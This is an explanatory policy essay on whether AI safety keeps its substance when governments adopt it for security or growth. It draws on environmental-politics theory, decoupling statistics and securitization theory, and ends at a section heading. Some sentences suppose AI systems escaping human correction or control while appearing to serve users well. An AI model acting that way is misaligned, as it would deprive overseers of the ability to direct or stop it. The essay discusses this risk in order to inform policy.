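# Can AI safety be tied to state security and economic growth without losing its substance?

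## What are state imperatives, and how would one tell if AI safety had been hollowed out?

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The harm can come from misuse, as when someone gets a model's help in making a weapon; from malfunction, as when a system fails at a job people depend on; or from loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. For years it mostly concerned researchers. Governments took it up on a new scale in the autumn of 2023, when US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, and Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute to study frontier models (the most capable models of the time).

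Governments have other priorities, though, so people who want them to act on AI safety are often told to show that it serves something the government already wants. The article *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, from the AI politics publication Transformer, gives examples. Using AI to develop vaccines could lower the risk from engineered pathogens, and would also please ministers who care about growth and innovation. A public body that tracks what AI can do helps a country defend itself. The advice is sensible, but a government that takes up safety for the sake of growth or security has no particular reason to keep the parts that serve neither.

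### Safety and security

Security differs from safety in that it always involves an adversary. At an airport, mechanics work on safety when they check engines for wear, and guards work on security when they scan bags for bombs. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) draws the distinction with much the same example, and adds that English is one of the few languages with separate words for the two. Chinese uses *ānquán* for both.

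*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for AI. Safety work tries to stop a system from harming the world around it, as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian, a chatbot misleads people or, in the extreme case, an AI escapes human control. Security work protects the system itself against people who would attack or exploit it, for instance by slipping bad examples into its training data or extracting private information from it.

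Safety and security call for different ways of thinking about risk. Someone worried about accidents can collect data on past failures and estimate the odds of the next one. Those odds are of little use against an attacker, because a fault that would occur by chance once in a million runs may occur every time if somebody knows how to trigger it. Security people therefore plan for the worst case. The two jobs also overlap, since an attacker who breaks a model's safeguards may go on to hurt people. For this reason, Qi and colleagues regard security as often necessary for safety.

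In older fields the division has shaped treaties and budgets. Diplomats negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, and different laws and different rules on sharing information grew up around each. In AI, the US National Science Foundation wrote work on defending systems against adversaries out of one of its safety programmes, while the Pentagon's research agency paid for exactly that work elsewhere. Qi and colleagues feared that officials with a narrow idea of safety would leave security out. The opposite danger matters more here. A government that thinks in terms of adversaries has an obvious reason to care about stolen models and AI-assisted attacks, and a weaker one to care about a system that goes wrong with nobody attacking it. (Governments also use "AI security" for remits wider or narrower than the dictionary would suggest, so the name of an office settles very little.)

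### The tasks a state cannot neglect

A state imperative is a task that a state must perform if it is to last. The political theorist John Dryzek and several co-authors made the idea central to the study of environmental politics. Dryzek's *Designs for Environmental Discourse Revisited* starts with the three tasks common to all states: establish order at home, stay secure among other states that may be hostile, and raise the money to pay for both. Hausknost's *The environmental state and the glass ceiling of transformation* (2019) restates the theory in order to criticise it. It counts five tasks for a modern democratic welfare state, adding economic growth and legitimation, which means keeping the public's acceptance of the state's rule and of the economic order.

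The growth imperative constrains governments whether or not officials like business. If a new rule threatens profits, investors put their money elsewhere, the economy turns down, tax receipts shrink and voters blame the government. Ministers can foresee this, so they often drop the rule before anyone has threatened them. Dryzek describes the constraint as automatic, and it holds for governments of any party.

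Of the five state imperatives, growth and legitimation emerged last. Dryzek, Hunold and colleagues (2002) argue in *Environmental transformation of the state* that each emerged as a group that had until then confronted the state from outside became part of it.

The first group was the bourgeoisie, the class of merchants and manufacturers that grew up under absolute monarchs. Monarchs needed revenue to keep order and fight wars, and profitable trade and industry gave them more to tax. A class that might have remained an opponent therefore shared an interest with the state. The state made promoting growth one of its own tasks, and the absolutist state became the liberal capitalist state.

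The second group was the organised working class. Capitalism brought slumps and great inequality, and workers' struggles against both threatened the stability of the state. Workers wanted economic inclusion, and governments needed them to accept the economic order. The welfare state met both needs through votes and social welfare. According to Hausknost, legitimation could join the state's older tasks because welfare, in the form it took, also helped to keep the growth economy running. The state adopted only the part of the movement's programme that fitted its existing tasks, so workers who had hoped to replace capitalism did not get that.

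Dryzek and colleagues thought environmental conservation might be the next to join the core state imperatives, through both growth and legitimation, and compared four countries to see how far this had happened. AI safety would be another candidate. Its advocates can also appeal to security, one of the oldest imperatives.

### Getting in without getting anything

In *Political inclusion and the dynamics of democratization*, Dryzek (1996) distinguishes authentic inclusion in the state from symbolic inclusion and sets two conditions for inclusion to benefit a group. First, the state must be able to absorb the group's defining concern into an established or emerging imperative. Second, the group's entry into the state must not drain civil society, the associations and campaigns outside government, of the people who keep pressure on the government.

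In the first condition, a movement's "defining" aim is the one without which it would have no reason to exist. Most movements also have aims that a ministry can accept without giving anything up, but accepting those does not meet the condition. For AI safety, the defining aim is presumably to prevent serious harm even when that requires sacrifices. A government that funds safety research but never delays anything because of a test result has not adopted that aim.

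A chapter title in *Green States and Social Movements* (Dryzek, Downes and colleagues, 2003), the book that grew out of this work, supplies two labels. Co-optive inclusion means that a movement enters government without influencing core policy, while effective inclusion means that its aims shape core policy. For example, a safety researcher might sit on a ministry's advisory board. If the board meets and publishes its advice but changes nothing, the inclusion is co-optive, and the researcher has been useful only to the ministry. If the defence minister postpones a new system because it failed the board's test, the inclusion is effective.

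Co-optation can work even on people who are hard to fool. Dryzek discusses Douglas Amy's argument about environmental mediation, in which developers, officials and environmentalists seek an agreement under a neutral chair. Amy held that these talks placated potential troublemakers with an illusion of participation, and that merely taking part as one reasonable party among several reduced a moral concern to one more interest to be traded against profits. Movements also change from within. *The Perils of Political Inclusion* (Hunold, Schlosberg and colleagues, 2003) describes groups that soften their positions to suit the mainstream and then fill up with full-time staff, managers and fund-raising specialists.

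Dryzek takes Amy's critique of mediation seriously but has a good answer to it. He says critics of mediation only ever recommend going back to courts, agencies and legislatures, where industry has just as great an advantage. He advises keeping part of the movement at a distance from the state, where it can still make trouble. The working class is a warning, since its independent public life shrank once its leaders had joined the welfare state. *Green states and social movements* accordingly argues that any green state depends on a movement that both confronts government and engages with it. Hunold and Dryzek (2002) argue in *Green Political Theory and the State* that the balance between the two depends on the country.

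AI safety fits this theory imperfectly. The bourgeoisie had capital that the state could tax, and workers could threaten the state's stability, but AI safety has mostly had experts. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an insider strategy produced the tangible early results, including Biden's order and Britain's institute, and only in the past couple of years have some advocates turned to protests, hunger strikes and public campaigns. A small expert community may gain access to government more easily than a mass movement does, but it has fewer other sources of influence if a government keeps employing its members and drops their aims.

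### How far to trust the theory

There are two serious problems with reasoning from state imperatives, and both bear on AI.

One weakness of the theory is that it can explain any policy after the fact. Eckersley (2020), in *Greening states and societies*, points out that an observer can always describe a policy as some balance of the listed imperatives. If a state did something that seemed to serve none of them, nobody could tell whether it was a mistake or a sign of a new imperative. Theorists also disagree about which imperative takes priority when two conflict. Marxist writers put growth first, while those who follow Max Weber might put the survival of the state first. A government that bars a company from selling a dangerous model abroad gives up some growth for security, and the theory alone cannot predict how often governments will do that.

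Hausknost raises the other problem, which is that the list of imperatives is cumulative, and a new one can join only if it is compatible with those already there. States can live with partial conflicts, as they have with welfare spending, which has strained budgets for decades. But in Hausknost's view, a state cannot take on an aim that fundamentally obstructs an older one, such as deliberately shrinking the economy. The same reasoning implies that a state could tolerate a few weeks of testing before an AI model's release, even though this would slow growth somewhat. A long halt to AI development, however, would put safety in direct conflict with growth, and with security too if rival states carried on.

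Eckersley leaves more room than that, because on this view states have real needs, but what those needs mean and how best to meet them are open to political argument and have changed over time. Environmentalists can therefore argue that a sustainable ecology is itself "essential to being a state", because a state overwhelmed by disasters can neither raise revenue nor keep order. People worried about loss of control can likewise argue that a government unable to stop the AI systems running its armed forces or power grid would be failing at the oldest tasks on the list. In that form, the appeal to security gives up very little of AI safety's substance, because the advocates and the state fear the same harm.

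The theory is best used as a guide to where pressure will come from. It cannot show on its own whether safety kept its substance in a given case. Judging that requires criteria fixed in advance, because without them people could call any outcome a success.

### Six tests

Hollowing out means keeping a policy's name and offices while its substance shrinks. Six questions cover most of the ways this can happen. An imaginary national Lift Inspectorate, founded after a run of accidents and revisited five years later, illustrates them.

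| Test | Question | At the founding | Five years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which harms count? | Any way a lift can hurt someone | Sabotage only |
| Strictness | What do the rules require? | Brakes must hold a fully loaded car | Owners should consider testing the brakes |
| Authority | Who can compel? | Inspectors can shut a lift down | Inspectors can write the owner a letter |
| Independence | Who judges? | Engineers on the public payroll | Engineers whom lift makers choose and pay |
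| Openness | Who can see the findings? | Anyone who reads the notice in the lobby | The owner |
| Durability | What survives a change of government? | Duties set out in an act of parliament | A programme the minister can end in an afternoon |

The lift inspectorate has kept its name. It may well have more staff and twice the budget, and its annual report on sabotage may be excellent. Anyone who counted offices and spending would conclude that lift safety was thriving, even though no one is responsible for dealing with ordinary wear, the most common cause of accidents.

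The tests need care when applied to real cases. They measure change, so each needs a baseline of what the institution covered and could do when it started. They can also give conflicting results. A government that comes to see AI as a threat to the nation might narrow the scope to attacks and weapons while giving inspectors, for the first time, the power to compel cooperation. Whether that is a good trade depends on which harms are no longer covered and how likely they are, and no formula combines the six scores. Some losses also have decent reasons. An inspector who has found a way to make a model explain nerve agents should not publish the method, so a drop in openness counts as hollowing out only when it goes further than the danger requires.

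A strong statute doesn't guarantee much by itself either. Congress backed the US Environmental Protection Agency with legal authority designed to force action and prevent capture by industry. Dryzek recounts that in the early 1980s President Reagan put people hostile to the very idea of environmental regulation in charge of the agency, and they turned it away from its mission. Any assessment of durability therefore has to cover who runs an agency and whether they use their powers, as well as what the law provides.

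### Was there ever anything to hollow out?

Someone could accept all of this and still reject the question on the grounds that "AI safety" never had a core to hollow out.

The term "AI safety" has lacked a settled meaning. Qi and colleagues found researchers using "safety" in incompatible ways. An influential 2016 paper focused mainly on accidents, a later one placed many security problems under safety, and some security specialists treat safety as part of security. The remit of the US AI Safety Institute was disputed almost from the start. At one official panel, some participants worried about expanded definitions of safety, while others insisted that the job required them. Earlier government statements are no clearer. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, quotes a 2018 G7 declaration that lists safety among concerns including accountability, liability, security, bias and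 misuse.

The meaning of "safety" varies even more between countries. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) maps how terms such as "safety" connect to other terms in official texts from 2023 to 2025. European Union texts tie safety to product certification. American texts use the language of markets and treat AI as a system to optimise. Chinese texts treat it as infrastructure for governing society, and security there includes social stability and control of information. The study calls the resulting frameworks "mutually unintelligible". The differences are real, but that description seems a bit strong, since these governments do negotiate with one another.

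The objection, however, applies only to scope, one of the six tests. Whether inspectors can compel a company to hand over a model, or who pays them, is a matter of record however "safety" is defined. Scope does depend on the definition, but a government's own first statement can serve as the baseline. On 1 November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions. If a later American policy covers only part of that, it has narrowed by the government's own standard.

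Engineers outside AI also have a firmer idea of safety than the quarrels suggest. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces it to the Cold War, when the first risk analyses of nuclear systems established risk thresholds, limits on how much danger a society is willing to bear. Safety-critical and defence systems still have to meet those limits. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, uses the phrase "safety revisionism" for what it sees as a retreat from such standards. Yet *Safety Co-Option* also reports that governments have agreed on no thresholds for AI, which is a real weakness in the strictness test. One can ask whether a lift's brakes still have to hold the same load, but with AI one can often ask only whether this year's requirements are looser than last year's, which may already have been too loose.

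### Chen's objection

Brian Chen, policy director at the research organisation Data & Society, made a different complaint two weeks after Harris spoke. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) grants that AI should be safe but objects to "safety" as a unifying label. Politicians like the label because it unites people who fear that AI could exterminate humanity with people concerned about what AI does now to workers, civil rights and the climate. But Chen argues that it produces a "techno-bureaucracy" of standards, audits and reporting requirements, which leaves alone the constant surveillance, extraction of people's data and declining power of workers that make AI profitable.

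Chen takes a precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and it framed this goal as a right to safety from "lawless violence", which left room for violence that was lawful. Reformers ended up arguing about whether the police followed proper procedure, governments modernised their police forces, and those forces later helped fill American prisons. Chen expects AI activists to be similarly reduced to demanding better audits of systems they would rather challenge outright.

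This objection is more serious than the complaint about definitions, because a safety regime could pass all six tests and still fail Chen's. The Lift Inspectorate, for example, was a good institution when it was founded, but its work did not extend to who owned the building.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the bureaucracy that grew in Murakawa's story was the police, who themselves used the force in question. An AI inspectorate does not build or sell the systems it inspects, so giving it more staff and power does not expand those systems. (The analogy gets closer if the state becomes a major buyer of AI and inspects its own purchases.) A regulator who can force a company to disclose what data it trained on also gives campaigners against data extraction evidence they can use, and a legislature that requires model testing can still pass a privacy or labour law. Chen acknowledges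 that Biden's order, issued under the safety banner, dealt with harms in housing, work and education, and that many advocacy groups applauded this.

Dryzek's theory suggests a further reply. If data extraction is a source of growth, a state will resist attacks on it however they are framed, even if critics drop the word "safety". Dryzek's answer to Amy also applies here. The critic has to show that some other route gives industry less of an advantage, and Chen's article does not describe one.

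Chen is still right about something the six tests would miss. The tests compare a policy with its original version, so they can detect that a harm has been dropped but not that it was never included. By Chen's account, much of the early safety agenda left out data extraction and the weakening of labour. A government that continues to ignore these harms has not hollowed out AI safety, but that does not help the people affected.

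## What did environmentalism gain and lose by being tied to economic growth?

Environmentalism is a well-documented case of a movement whose aims governments came to present as good for economic growth. In the 1960s and 1970s, many environmentalists blamed growth for smog and poisoned rivers, and wanted less growth. By the 1990s, governments in northern Europe preferred ecological modernization, the idea that environmental protection and economic growth can support each other through cleaner technology and better regulation. This approach has worked well for protecting rivers but much less well for protecting the climate.

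### An idea from the German Greens

Ecological modernization took shape in West Germany in the early 1980s. *Risk society and ecological modernisation* (Cohen, 1997) credits the sociologist Joseph Huber with first proposing the theory. The other central German figure was the political scientist Martin Jänicke. According to *Reflections on the potentials of ecological modernization as a social theory* (Buttel, 2000), Huber was reacting to "fundamentalists" among the German Greens, such as Rudolf Bahro, who were hostile to industrial modernity. The party's "realists" wanted to reform industry, and Huber gave them the argument that further modernization could clean up the pollution modern industry had caused.

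The Dutch sociologists Arthur Mol and Gert Spaargaren later did the most to develop this into a theory for English-speaking readers. The early version predicted that capitalist democracies would tend to become cleaner as they developed. By the late 1990s its supporters were asking, more cautiously, which political processes lead to that result and which block it.

Buttel thinks the idea spread mainly because it was useful, not because it was a very precise theory. Its main competitor, sustainable development, came from policy for poorer and more rural countries and gave little guidance on the factories and cities of rich ones. North American sociologists had explained so thoroughly why industrial societies destroy nature that they had trouble accounting for any improvement, even though Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland were clearly making some.

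Maarten Hajer was less enthusiastic about ecological modernization in a 1995 book. He treated it as a way of talking that had come to dominate environmental policy, helped by a 1984 conference on environment and economics at the OECD, a group of rich industrial countries. As Buttel summarises the argument, this way of talking could even weaken pressure for reform by hiding how far rising consumption undermines a state's efforts to protect the environment.

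Christoff (1996), in *Ecological modernisation, ecological modernities*, similarly worried that the term "ecological modernisation" had so many meanings that it might "serve to legitimise" further destruction, and so separated weak uses from strong ones. In its weak form, ecological modernisation is a job for engineers and managers, who bleach paper without chlorine or design cars that burn less fuel. Dryzek describes a stronger form in which the public also debates how the economy is organised. The difference matters because, as Dryzek points out, cleaner cars achieve nothing if people buy more of them and drive each one further. The weak form offers no way to deal with that problem, but under the strong form people can at least ask why they need to drive so much.

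### How the bargain works

When a factory lets solvent run off into a river, it wastes material the owner paid for, so recovering the solvent saves money. Dryzek lists other economic benefits of a clean environment: workers are healthier, the water that firms draw from the river needs less treatment, and companies profit from selling pollution-control equipment.

Sometimes a factory owner needs a law to do something profitable because nobody at the factory will look for the saving until a rule forces them to. A rule that covers every factory also guarantees a market for whoever invents a better filter, and if other countries later adopt the same standard, the inventor can export. Ministers can therefore defend regulation as industrial policy.

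But at some point recovering the solvent costs more than it is worth, and from then on the factory owner's interests again conflict with protecting the river. Dryzek argues that environmental regulation as a whole ran into something like this. The rules adopted around 1970 brought obvious improvements, but by the 1980s people were arguing over whether further efforts were worth their cost. Ecological modernization postpones the point where reducing pollution stops saving money, because new technology keeps creating new savings. Its supporters have to hope that this continues for as long as there is harm left to remove.

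The bargain also changed what governments expected of environmentalists. Hausknost describes organisations that first criticised industrial capitalism as a whole, then built up expertise on particular problems because that gained them influence. One German federal official explained that having a reasonable concern means having "a proposal to solve a real problem". A busy official would understandably want this, but it excludes anyone whose concern is that nobody has a solution yet.

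### Four countries

Dryzek and colleagues compared the United States, Norway, Germany and Britain, which differ in how they let organised groups influence government. They concluded that the United States led the world in environmental policy around 1970, Norway then overtook it, and Germany was in front by the early 2000s, while Britain lagged throughout.

The United States took the lead in environmental policy by passing several major laws within a few years. Schreurs (2009), in *The institutionalization of environmental movements*, starts with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 and the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, and Congress added laws on water pollution and pesticides in 1972. The motive was mostly legitimation, the state's need to keep public acceptance. Hausknost recalls that in the 1960s pollution had become something people could see and smell, when many of them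 were attacking the whole economic system. Environmental laws offered a way to win back some of those critics.

American policy then stalled in what Dryzek describes as a standoff between supporters and opponents of the 1970 rules, which politicians have "barely updated since". Almost nobody in American politics argued that cleaner production could help the economy, so new environmental measures looked like a cost, and politicians usually put the economy first.

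Norway often gave organised groups seats on official committees, so moderate environmentalists could regularly bargain with ministries and industry. Its prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, chaired the United Nations commission that popularised the term "sustainable development" in 1987. Norway's Deep Ecologists, who wanted a far more radical break with industrial society, lost most of their political relevance at home over the same decade.

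In Germany, the anti-nuclear movement had no access to policymaking in the 1980s, but governments still cancelled nuclear projects and tightened environmental policy. Dryzek takes this as evidence that a movement can influence a state from outside. The German state and business also had a tradition of negotiating agreements, and environmental policy has relied on industry's support. German environmentalists therefore had both an outside movement that worried politicians and an economic argument that reassured manufacturers. Britain under Margaret Thatcher had little of either, because the government kept its distance from most organised groups and tended to see regulation as a burden on business.

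The ranking has since changed a good deal. Machin, Ziglioli and colleagues (2025), in *Imaginaries of the sustainable state in Europe*, cite a 2025 index of climate performance that ranks Britain 6th, Norway 9th and Germany 16th. Such indices are crude, and Machin and colleagues describe British policy as underwhelming compared with British targets. They also note that Germany's large emissions cuts since 1990 came partly from the closure of East German power plants and factories after reunification, which had little to do with ecological modernization. Norway gets nearly all its electricity from renewable sources but produces oil, and critics say it keeps its oil policy separate from its climate policy.

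The four-country comparison is useful evidence about how a movement gets into government. It's weaker evidence that a movement gets better results by tying itself to economic growth, because the country that supposedly did this worst later overtook the one that did it best.

### What the numbers show

If the bargain works, output should grow while environmental harm grows more slowly (relative decoupling) or falls (absolute decoupling). Only absolute decoupling helps the climate, because warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air, not the amount emitted per euro of output.

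In *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use*, Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) narrowed more than 11,000 references to 835 relevant studies. They found that relative decoupling was common for both raw materials and greenhouse gases. Long-term absolute decoupling was rare, although some industrialised countries had recently achieved it for carbon dioxide.

Relative decoupling can happen while total material use rises. One of the reviewed studies found that the amount of material used per dollar of world output fell by nearly two thirds between 1900 and 2005. Annual material use still grew about 8-fold, because the economy grew about 23-fold.

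Trade makes decoupling harder to measure. If a country closes a steelworks and imports its steel instead, its territorial emissions fall, but global emissions do not. Researchers therefore also count consumption-based emissions, which include those from producing imported goods. Haberl and colleagues found that decoupling was weaker on this measure. They concluded that the rates of decoupling seen so far could not deliver large, rapid emissions cuts, and that governments would also need strictly enforced limits on total emissions and policies to restrain consumption.

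The rate matters because economic growth offsets part of each year's fall in emissions per unit of output. If output grows by a share *g* each year and emissions per unit of output fall by a share *d*, each year's emissions are the previous year's multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*). With 2% growth and a 3.5% fall in emissions per unit, that is 1.02 × 0.965, or about 0.984, so total emissions drop by about 1.6% a year.

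| Growth in output | Fall in emissions per unit of output | Change in total emissions | Years to halve emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | +0.5% a year | Never |
| 2% | 3.5% | −1.6% a year | 44 |
| 0% | 3.5% | −3.5% a year | 19 to 20 |
| 2% | 8.5% | −6.7% a year | 10 |

The top row shows relative decoupling, in which emissions per unit of output fall every year but total emissions still rise. In the second row, growth cancels out more than half of the technical progress. To halve emissions in ten years while keeping 2% annual growth, a government would have to cut emissions per unit of output by about 8.5% a year.

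Some real countries have been close to the second row. Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, examined 36 countries and found 11, including Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, whose consumption-based carbon dioxide emissions fell steadily between 2013 and 2019 while their economies grew every year. These 11 countries cut emissions by an average of 1.6% a year. If each continued at its own rate, they would take an average of 223 years to cut their emissions by 95%.

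Vogel and Hickel compared this with what the 2015 Paris climate agreement would require. They calculated how much carbon dioxide the world could still emit with an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, and divided it among countries in proportion to population. To stay within their shares, the 11 countries would have had to be cutting emissions by 30% a year by 2025. Vogel and Hickel conclude that green growth isn't happening and that rich countries should stop pursuing growth.

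Their figures support the first conclusion better than the second. Britain came closest to its target, with emissions per unit of output falling 5.3% a year and total emissions falling 3.1%. If the British economy had stopped growing and technical progress had somehow continued at the same rate, total emissions would have fallen 5.3% a year, but Vogel and Hickel's standard required cuts of 16% a year by 2025. Ending growth would have closed only about a sixth of the gap, and most of the problem was that clean technology arrived too slowly. The standard is also very demanding, because dividing the remaining carbon budget by population leaves rich countries little compared with what they emit each year. But cuts of 1.6% a year are also too slow for the 11 countries to reach net zero by 2050, the goal governments have widely promised to meet.

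(Germany, the supposed leader, was among the five of the 11 that fell furthest short, while Britain, the laggard, did best.)

### The glass ceiling

Hausknost's explanation for why states cleaned up their rivers and then struggled with carbon depends on separating two things that people usually lump together as "sustainability". Lifeworld sustainability means that everyday life stays comfortable and secure, with incomes, cars and pensions as well as clean air, safe food and green places to walk. System sustainability means that the planet can support this way of life in the long run.

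Car exhaust illustrates the difference. A catalytic converter removes most of the gases that made streets unpleasant and unhealthy, at modest cost and without the driver giving up the car. The exhaust also contains carbon dioxide, which doesn't harm people on the street but adds to warming everywhere for a very long time. Until a good electric car exists, the surest way to cut carbon dioxide is to drive less.

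Voters judge governments by the lifeworld, the conditions they experience directly. A democratic state depends on their acceptance, so it will act against fumes, but it will act against carbon dioxide only in ways that leave everyday life as pleasant as before. Hausknost calls this limit a glass ceiling because it is unstated and governments discover it only when they reach it.

Hausknost divides the history into three stages. From the 1960s, states tried to control local pollution and largely succeeded. From the 1980s, they took up global problems in the name of sustainable development, relying on voluntary schemes, eco-labels, incentives and a few taxes, with poor results. In the third, current stage, they have promised to remove nearly all fossil carbon from their economies by about 2050. This may require people to change what they eat and how they travel, and the public tends to stop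 supporting climate policy when it requires such changes.

Marxist writers often say that companies and their profits stand in the way of a green economy. Hausknost agrees, but adds that ordinary voters also like what high energy use provides, so removing the current elites would not be enough.

According to the argument, by dealing with the harms that people could see, governments relieved the political pressure that might have made them deal with less visible ones. In the 1970s, activists could point to a stinking river as proof that industrial society was destroying itself. Once the state had cleaned the river, they lost their most visible evidence for that broader claim, although total emissions and resource use were still rising.

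### What the defenders can say

Supporters of ecological modernization have been answering critics like Hausknost for decades. In *Ecological Modernisation Theory in Debate*, Mol and Spaargaren (2000) review early disputes with neo-Marxists and with people who wanted to dismantle industry. They say these disputes helped form the theory but that some no longer matter. According to Buttel, Mol's main complaint about radical environmentalists is that they want ecological reasoning to replace economic reasoning, when they can realistically hope only for the two to be weighed against each other.

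The defenders have some evidence on their side. Hausknost wrote in 2019 that measures such as greenhouse gas emissions could "at best be relatively decoupled" from growth. Vogel and Hickel, who are no friends of green growth, found 11 countries doing better than that, even after counting imports. These countries were reducing a harm that their own voters could barely perceive. Hausknost can reply that they did so slowly and without asking much of anyone, which is what the theory predicts. (Hausknost was also one of the authors of the review by Haberl and colleagues, so the two works are not independent witnesses.)

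The ozone layer is a harder case. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in old refrigerators and spray cans, damaged it on a planetary scale. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them and later to phase them out. Chemical companies had found substitutes, so people kept their refrigerators. This was a gain in system sustainability, and it did not require a new kind of state. It suggests that the ceiling can move, because each good substitute lets a state go further without making voters give up something they value.

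Hausknost partly allows for this by saying that the ceiling can shift within limits. But that makes the theory hard to test, because any success can be counted as below the ceiling. A clearer question is whether substitutes will arrive before the damage becomes too great, and for carbon, the decoupling figures up to 2019 are discouraging.

The possible ways out that Hausknost suggests are not very encouraging either. Climate damage might get bad enough for voters to demand drastic action, but by then it could be too late, and voters might choose to build sea walls rather than cut emissions. People might come to value a life with less consumption, though Hausknost suspects this would require a state no longer organised around paid work. Citizens might vote directly on how firms may produce things, which could get round vested interests, but consumers would still be reluctant to give up much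 themselves. Hausknost admits that these ideas are speculative. Ecological modernization has kept its place partly because its critics have not found anything that works better.

### Was environmental policy hollowed out?

By the six tests set out earlier, the results are mixed, and they look different depending on the baseline.

Compared with government policy before 1970, environmentalism gained in nearly every respect. Agencies gained the power to compel polluters to comply. Policy widened from smoke and sewage to the climate. It also became more open. Dryzek reports that environmental policy led other fields in right-to-know laws, public inquiries and impact assessments that require public comment. The American statutes have lasted for more than half a century, though Congress has neglected them.

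Environmentalism lost strictness and authority, mostly on global problems. A factory that discharges poison into a river breaks the law, but for a long time governments responded to rising carbon emissions with labels, incentives and voluntary agreements. It is harder to tell whether regulators also became less independent of industry. Governments that rely on industry's support for their environmental policy have an obvious reason to listen to industry about how strict it should be, but that alone does not show that inspectors enforced the rules leniently.

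Compared with its original aims, environmentalism lost the most in scope. Official policy almost entirely dropped the question of whether rich societies should keep expanding their consumption. Machin and colleagues found a recent example in Germany, where the government promises climate protection, prosperity and industrial strength all at once and relies on technologies, such as hydrogen and carbon capture, that are not yet fully developed for the job. They remark that it is hard to dissent from such a "win-win picture". Voters who doubt that the technology will be ready in time have no specific proposal to vote against.

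Where governments could reduce a harm without hurting growth, environmentalists gained effective inclusion, meaning that their aims shaped core policy. On other harms, their inclusion was mostly co-optive, with many meetings and little influence.

### Where the analogy to AI holds and where it fails

Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts or leaks their data, much as people noticed stinking rivers, and companies lose business over it. Fixing such faults helps growth, as recovering solvent does, and might create a market in testing and certification. Loss of control is more like carbon dioxide, because a system that could one day escape correction may serve its users perfectly well until then. The environmental record suggests that a government pursuing growth will deal with the faults that customers notice and leave the rest to research programmes and voluntary promises. Fixing the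 visible faults may then make the public less worried about AI in general, as cleaning up rivers made people less worried about industry.

The same arithmetic applies to AI, but safety may have to improve faster. Economies grow by about 2% a year, while the use of a new technology can double. If it does, the rate of serious failures per use has to halve that year just to keep the total number of failures constant. A company could truthfully report that its product was safer than ever while the number of people harmed by it rose.

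The comparison with AI safety fails because the harms differ. Most pollution does its damage gradually, so a country that misses its emissions target by a year has made the problem somewhat worse but can try harder the next year. This is only roughly true of the climate, since extinct species don't come back and some changes may be impossible to reverse once they begin. The worst AI accidents might happen only once. If people permanently lost control of a powerful system, neither a good earlier record nor later improvement could make up for it. The growth bargain suits harms that a society can reduce gradually and correct as it goes, but that is no reason to expect it to work on a harm that has to be prevented the first time.

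Hausknost's worry about delay therefore applies more strongly to AI. People can feel the climate warming before the worst effects arrive. Smaller AI accidents might give the public a similar warning, but they might not, and nobody can plan on an accident that is serious enough to prompt action but not catastrophic.

The other large difference is the availability of substitutes. A refrigerator without chlorofluorocarbons keeps food just as cold, and a wind turbine makes the same electricity as a coal plant, at least when the wind blows. In both cases people wanted the service and didn't care about the pollutant. With AI, customers are often paying for the same capability that creates the danger. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them. A developer can't remove that skill and still have an equally good product to sell.

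This difference has exceptions. Some jobs need only a narrow system, and a company can restrict who uses a powerful one. The nearest equivalent to a clean refrigerator would be a highly capable system that reliably does what people intend and accepts correction. If researchers learned to build one at reasonable cost, much of the conflict between safety and growth would disappear, and governments would need little persuading. Chemical companies had workable alternatives within reach when governments agreed to phase out the gases that damaged the ozone layer. AI developers do not yet have such a system, so a government that ties safety to growth today is relying on an invention that may come late.

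The environmental analogy is too pessimistic in one respect. Rich countries could tolerate carbon emissions for so long partly because much of the damage fell on other places and later generations. A government that lost control of AI systems running its own power grid or army would suffer immediately and at home. Governments have a strong security reason to prevent that, but only a weak economic one.

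## What happened to other issues when governments made them security matters?

Governments have a strong security reason to keep control of their AI systems, but that does not guarantee good policy. Since the late 1990s, diplomats and campaigners have asked governments to treat AIDS, Ebola and climate change as security threats, hoping for more money and faster action. Money and soldiers did arrive for the two diseases, but the security argument deserves less of the credit than it first appears to. It also tended to narrow the problem that governments set out to solve.

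### How an issue becomes a security matter

Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to count as a security matter. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main book of the Copenhagen School of security studies.

Suppose that during a drought a president tells parliament that the nation will not survive unless the government can seize private wells. In the theory's terms, the president is the securitizing actor, the person who makes the claim. The nation is the referent object, the thing that needs protection. The drought is the existential threat, parliament is the audience, and seizing the wells is the extraordinary measure, which nobody would accept in an ordinary dry summer. If parliament refuses, the president has made only a "securitizing move". If it agrees, the drought has become a security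 matter and the government can act outside the usual rules. (When the referent object is humanity as a whole, theorists speak of macrosecuritization.)

*Securitization and Desecuritization* (Wæver, 1995) treats "security" as a speech act, meaning that saying the word performs an action, as making a promise does. A leader who calls a drought a security matter claims a special right to do whatever is necessary, and nobody has to measure the drought first. The theory explains how leaders get emergency powers, but not whether they should have them.

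The audience is the vaguest part. According to the review article *'Securitization' revisited*, Buzan and colleagues require only that a claim gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, but do not say how to detect this. There may also be several audiences. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, British Prime Minister Tony Blair won the vote in Parliament but not the support of the public. In *HIV/AIDS and securitization theory* (2013), Colin McInnes and Simon Rushton add that securitization comes in degrees, and that members of the same audience can disagree about how far it has gone. Because it is so uncertain who was persuaded of what, it is safer to judge a case by what governments did next.

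### Why the theory's authors preferred ordinary politics

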